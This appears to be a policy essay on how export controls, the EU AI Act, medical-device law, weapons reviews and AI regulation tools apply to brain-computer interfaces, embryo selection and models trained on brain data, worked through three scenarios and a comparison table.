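The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Two-Day Hybrid Conference at the Department of Commerce* (2023) reports only 18 comments on export controls for BCIs, most of which argued that the devices help paralysed patients and should stay uncontrolled. The implant company Blackrock Neurotech asked the agency not to control devices used for rehabilitation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022).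 Laboratories also worried that they might need licences for their own staff, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export.

Officials were still concerned when they met researchers and patients in February 2023. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, contrasted ALS research with some people's visions of "superman in combat". Jen French, who has tetraplegia and uses an implant to move her paralysed muscles, urged officials not to fall for hype about human augmentation. Since then, researchers have measured large gains only in patients, which supports her view.

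The agency has not finalised any controls specific to BCIs, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), but ordinary export law can still apply. The firm describes a $1.7 million penalty against a company over exports of equipment that records single neurons in animals' brains. The agency suspended the penalty on condition that the company complete an audit and commit no more violations.

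Respondents in 2018 warned that if the United States acted alone, research would move to countries without controls, and several preferred common rules. American law provides a route to such rules by requiring the Secretary of State to propose controls on a technology to the relevant multilateral export-control groups once the government identifies it as emerging and essential to national security. The main group for dual-use technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members. It decides by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block a proposal. China is not a member and would not have to follow any controls the group agreed on.

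AI export controls have a clearer target in advanced chips, a bottleneck with no equivalent in BCIs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

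On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry announced draft controls that would require exporters to register 40 more items in AI, biotechnology and solar power, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. AsiaOne counted 23 AI technologies in the draft, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but lets foreign customers use one through a website.

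It is unclear whether the biotechnology items include BCIs, but an AI item might cover decoding software that uses a listed technique. China already treats some genetic methods more strictly, and since December 2023 its export catalogue has banned the export of gene-editing and cell-cloning technology for use in humans.

UNIDIR's suggested export controls for neurotechnology are more precise than the Treasury's clause because they distinguish high-resolution sensors from those in a cheap headband. Exporters would still need a numerical definition of "high-resolution", and engineers would have to revise it as ordinary medical devices improved.

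### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to a BCI if its software is an AI system, which the Act defines partly by the ability to infer from data how to produce an output. A decoder that learns to recognise a user's intentions would usually qualify, but a headset that delivers a fixed electric current would not, even though it acts on the brain more directly.

Recital 29, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, states that "machine-brain interfaces" could make manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. Courts can use the recital to interpret Article 5, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

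The ban could cover the attack that Carter imagined, in which a headset makes its wearer more willing to take risks. A prosecutor would have to prove that the headset changed the wearer's decisions and that harm resulted, which would be difficult if the change were slight. The ban would not cover a device that openly improves its user's memory, because nobody would be manipulating the user.

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions from biometric data, which is broad enough to cover many brain signals. Under another recital, physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, so an employer could still use a headset to detect a tired driver. The Act is less clear on whether a headset that measures attention counts as emotion recognition, though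 attention is what schools and employers have most often wanted to measure.

Both bans have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act as passed in 2024 also treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Makers of such devices must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, though these duties take effect later than the bans.

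The EU AI Act protects workers and pupils reasonably well, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does nothing about an army that gives implants to its analysts. It also largely exempts research before a product reaches the market, and it does not address whether healthy people should become more capable.

### Device approval as governance

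Medical-device law gives regulators much stronger powers over implants than most AI regulators have over models. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test a risky implant on people, and it must show that the device is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall. AI reformers who want outside testing and powers to stop a release are asking for similar powers over models.

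Medical device regulators could restrain enhancement without a new law by refusing trials in healthy people if the surgery was too dangerous. That restraint would weaken as surgery became safer. American doctors are also allowed to use an approved device for purposes its maker never tested. If Neuralink won approval for patients with ALS, a surgeon could in principle implant the device in a healthy customer, though hospitals, insurers and the threat of lawsuits would discourage it.

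The FDA generally does not enforce device requirements against low-risk wellness products, such as many headbands sold for relaxation. The EU regulates wearable brain stimulators more strictly, so the same product may be tightly regulated in one country but not in another.

In China, NEO's approval for a narrow group of patients limits what the company can market it for. The regulator also issued China's first medical BCI standard in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. The standard defines terms but doesn't limit what a device may do. Negotiators need a shared definition before they can restrict anything, and even within the US government, the Treasury, GAO and the Bureau of Industry and Security all describe BCIs differently. A joint committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, has worked on BCI standards since 2022.

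Regulators from the United States, China and the EU already meet in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The forum cannot bind them, but it could develop a common test for lasting harm or a shared register of failed implants. These measures would be much easier to agree on than an arms treaty because every country wants safe devices for its patients. However, governments could not use them to determine whether a safe device had given a rival's soldiers an advantage.

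### Weapons law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States, India and Israel have not, though the American military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

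An implant that sends commands to an armed drone is part of a weapon system, so the Article 36 review should include it. An implant that only keeps a guard alert is harder to classify. Reviewers might call it medical equipment or a way of preparing soldiers, in which case they would have no duty to examine it. If the same implant later received software for controlling weapons, the army would need a new review.

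The review focuses on how a weapon affects the enemy and civilians. A reviewer would ask whether operators could direct attacks at military targets and stop an attack that went wrong. For a BCI, the reviewer would need to test how often the decoder misreads the operator. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the decoder makes fewer than one error in 1,000 commands, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive error-free commands, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A system with an 86.5 per cent success rate, like the one tested in China, would almost certainly make an error within the first few dozen.

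Article 36 has two weaknesses as a global control. Each state reviews its own weapons, and it does not have to publish the result or even admit that a review took place. The article also does not forbid a weapon for being too effective. An implant that let one operator do the work of twenty would pass if it were otherwise lawful, even though a rival would fear that advantage.

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions deal mainly with agents that harm people. The chemical convention covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its effect on the body, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as medicine. It lists BZ, a drug that causes confusion and hallucinations, which the United States once stockpiled. A chemical attack that made enemy commanders unable to think would therefore be illegal even if they all recovered.

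Law enforcement is another permitted purpose, and it has caused disputes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-like drug into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the convention's members decided by vote that the law enforcement purpose does not cover the use of aerosolized drugs that act on the central nervous system.

Neither convention prevents an army from improving its own soldiers' thinking. Armies have given their troops stimulants since the Second World War, and giving a soldier modafinil to stay awake is not a chemical attack. Gene therapy is less certain, because a virus that carried new genes into soldiers' brains would be a biological agent, and the biological convention allows such agents only for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army would probably call the treatment protective, but other states could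 object that making soldiers better at fighting is not peaceful. No state has tested the question. Electrodes are not chemicals or organisms, so neither convention covers BCIs.

### AI tools that might transfer

Capability tests work well for military BCIs. AI developers test a model by giving it difficult tasks, and an army could likewise measure how many drones an operator controls with and without an implant. For embryo selection, regulators could require a company to show how well its predictive score distinguishes siblings, which would expose exaggerated claims without anyone having to test a child.

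Thresholds like those for AI training compute would work badly for augmentation. More computation has generally produced better AI models, though it is an imperfect measure of their ability. Electrode counts are a much worse measure. NEO has eight electrodes and Neuralink's device has 1,024, yet neither makes a healthy person more intelligent. Capping the number of embryos a couple can choose from would also achieve little. Reducing it from ten to five would cut the average gain by only about a quarter, because k falls from 1.54 to 1.16, and it would hurt couples who need many embryos to have a baby.

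A threshold based on the procedure would make more sense. Governments could require special permission to start a pregnancy with an embryo made from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm, regardless of how many embryos the laboratory produced. This would cover iterated embryo selection without restricting ordinary IVF.

Licences are easier to apply to augmentation because medicine already uses them. Britain licenses its fertility clinics and allows them to test embryos only for approved medical conditions. A clinic that breaks the rules may lose its right to operate. AI regulators could learn from this system. Licensing each augmented person would be different, because withdrawing the licence would restrict what that person could do with their own mind.

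Incident reporting would also work for devices, with some changes. Companies already report injuries to medical regulators, but they should also report errors such as a decoder misreading a command, which may reveal a dangerous fault even when nobody is hurt. Genetic methods need long-term health records instead.

Pausing AI development is simple in principle because a company can stop a training run, save its work and resume later. A regulator can pause new implant operations, but existing users would still need repairs and software support. A general pause on IVF would deprive some patients of their last chance to have a child. A pause only on predicting embryos' intelligence would cause far less harm, because clinics could still treat infertility and screen for disease.

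A non-binding declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, may already cover military BCIs. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing and the ability to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. Many BCI decoders are AI, so these commitments should apply to them without new text. China has not endorsed the declaration, which makes it less useful to the United States and China, the two countries most interested in BCIs.

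### Implants for drone operators

Suppose an army secretly gives implants to 200 healthy drone operators, using its own budget and devices from a domestic company. The US investment ban would matter only if the company were in one of the five named countries and sought American investment. Export controls might delay the programme if it needed foreign electrodes, though 200 implants would be easy to smuggle.

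The EU AI Act exempts the programme. Medical regulators may have assessed the company's civilian trials, but they would not judge whether the army needed the device. The only existing legal tool aimed at the programme itself is a weapons review, which the army's own lawyers would carry out.

A rival would learn nothing from that review unless the army shared it. States could agree to publish a summary of how they test brain-controlled weapons, including the error rate and the time needed to stop an attack, without revealing the implant's design. Rivals would still have trouble verifying the figures. But armies already want reliable weapons, so disclosure might be easier to obtain than a promise not to build them.

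### An embryo clinic with foreign clients

A clinic in a permissive country could offer to rank embryos by predicted IQ for couples from abroad, and part of this trade already exists. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that couples in Britain were getting their embryos' genetic data from clinics and sending it to an American company, which ranked the embryos by traits including IQ. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos on this basis, but the couples could see the ranking before deciding which embryo to transfer.

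AI and security rules hardly affect this business, because the clinic is not making a weapon and a couple who buy a test are not investing in the company. The Treasury's proposed biotechnology list includes sequencing and bioinformatics tools, so it might stop Americans from investing in a Chinese firm that developed the scores, but it would not affect an American firm with foreign customers.

The EU AI Act might apply to genetic scoring software offered in Europe, but a simple genetic score is a weighted sum, which may not count as AI. Medical device law also covers these scores poorly, since a predicted IQ is not a diagnosis. In March 2025, a US federal court struck down the FDA's rule on tests that laboratories develop for their own use, which makes it harder for the agency to demand proof that such scores work.

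Consumer-protection law may be the most useful tool in the short term, because authorities can act against a company that exaggerates its results. Governments that want to restrict embryo selection itself would need to license clinics and cooperate to some extent across borders. Clinics could agree to ignore embryo rankings that would be illegal in a couple's home country, but couples could still travel to a clinic that had not agreed. Laws on germline editing would not help, because the clinic would not be editing anything.

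### A model trained on brain data

Finally, a company might train a large AI model on recordings from many brains, so that the model can decode a new user's signals with little calibration. AI rules fit this case best, because the model is software that a company owns. The Treasury's proposal would cover a Chinese developer twice, as a maker of AI and as a maker of BCI software.

Compute thresholds would probably miss it, however. Neuralink's 50,000 hours of training recordings provide a useful example. If software divided them into 50 pieces, or tokens, per second, they would contain:

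50,000 × 3,600 × 50 = 9 × 10⁹ tokens

A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens. A model with a billion parameters that saw the data once would need:

6 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is nearly 200 times below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring, and even further below 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If the software made a separate token for each of 1,024 electrodes, the total would rise to about 5.5 × 10²². That would trigger monitoring under MIRI's draft but would still be well below its ban and the EU's threshold.

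A model that only turns brain signals into cursor movements might also fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because it performs a narrow task, whatever its size. If a company used it to infer workers' emotions, the ban in Article 5 would apply. If it became part of an implant, medical regulators would assess it. These rules would apply because of how the model was used, and none would restrict it merely because it could read many different brains.

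Data controls have a similar problem. Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted transfers of bulk health and biometric data to China and five other countries, but its rule has no separate category for brain recordings. If officials treated them as health data, the restriction would apply only to data on at least 10,000 people. Neuralink has implanted devices in only a few dozen people, so thousands of hours of very detailed recordings could fall below that threshold. The hours and precision of brain recordings matter as much as the number of people recorded.

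UNIDIR's proposal to control exports of models trained on brain data would fill part of this gap. Governments could limit the controls to models that work with high-resolution sensors or have a military use, so that hospitals could still share ordinary medical decoders.

The same tools therefore give very different results in the three cases:

| Tool | Drone-operator implants | Embryo clinic | Brain-data model |
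|---|---|---|---|
| US investment proposal | Only American money for suppliers in named countries | Perhaps, for score developers in named countries | Yes, for developers in named countries |
| Export controls | Foreign parts, if listed | Almost no effect | Advanced chips now, the model if governments list it |
| EU AI Act | Exempt | Perhaps the scoring software | Yes, for certain uses |
| Device approval | Civilian trials of the same device | Little or no effect | Yes, once it is part of a medical device |
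| Article 36 review | Yes, but the army reviews itself | No | Only as part of a weapon |
| Biological and chemical conventions | No | No | No |
| Training-compute threshold | No | No | Probably too small |
| Clinic licences | No | Yes, within the licensing country | No |
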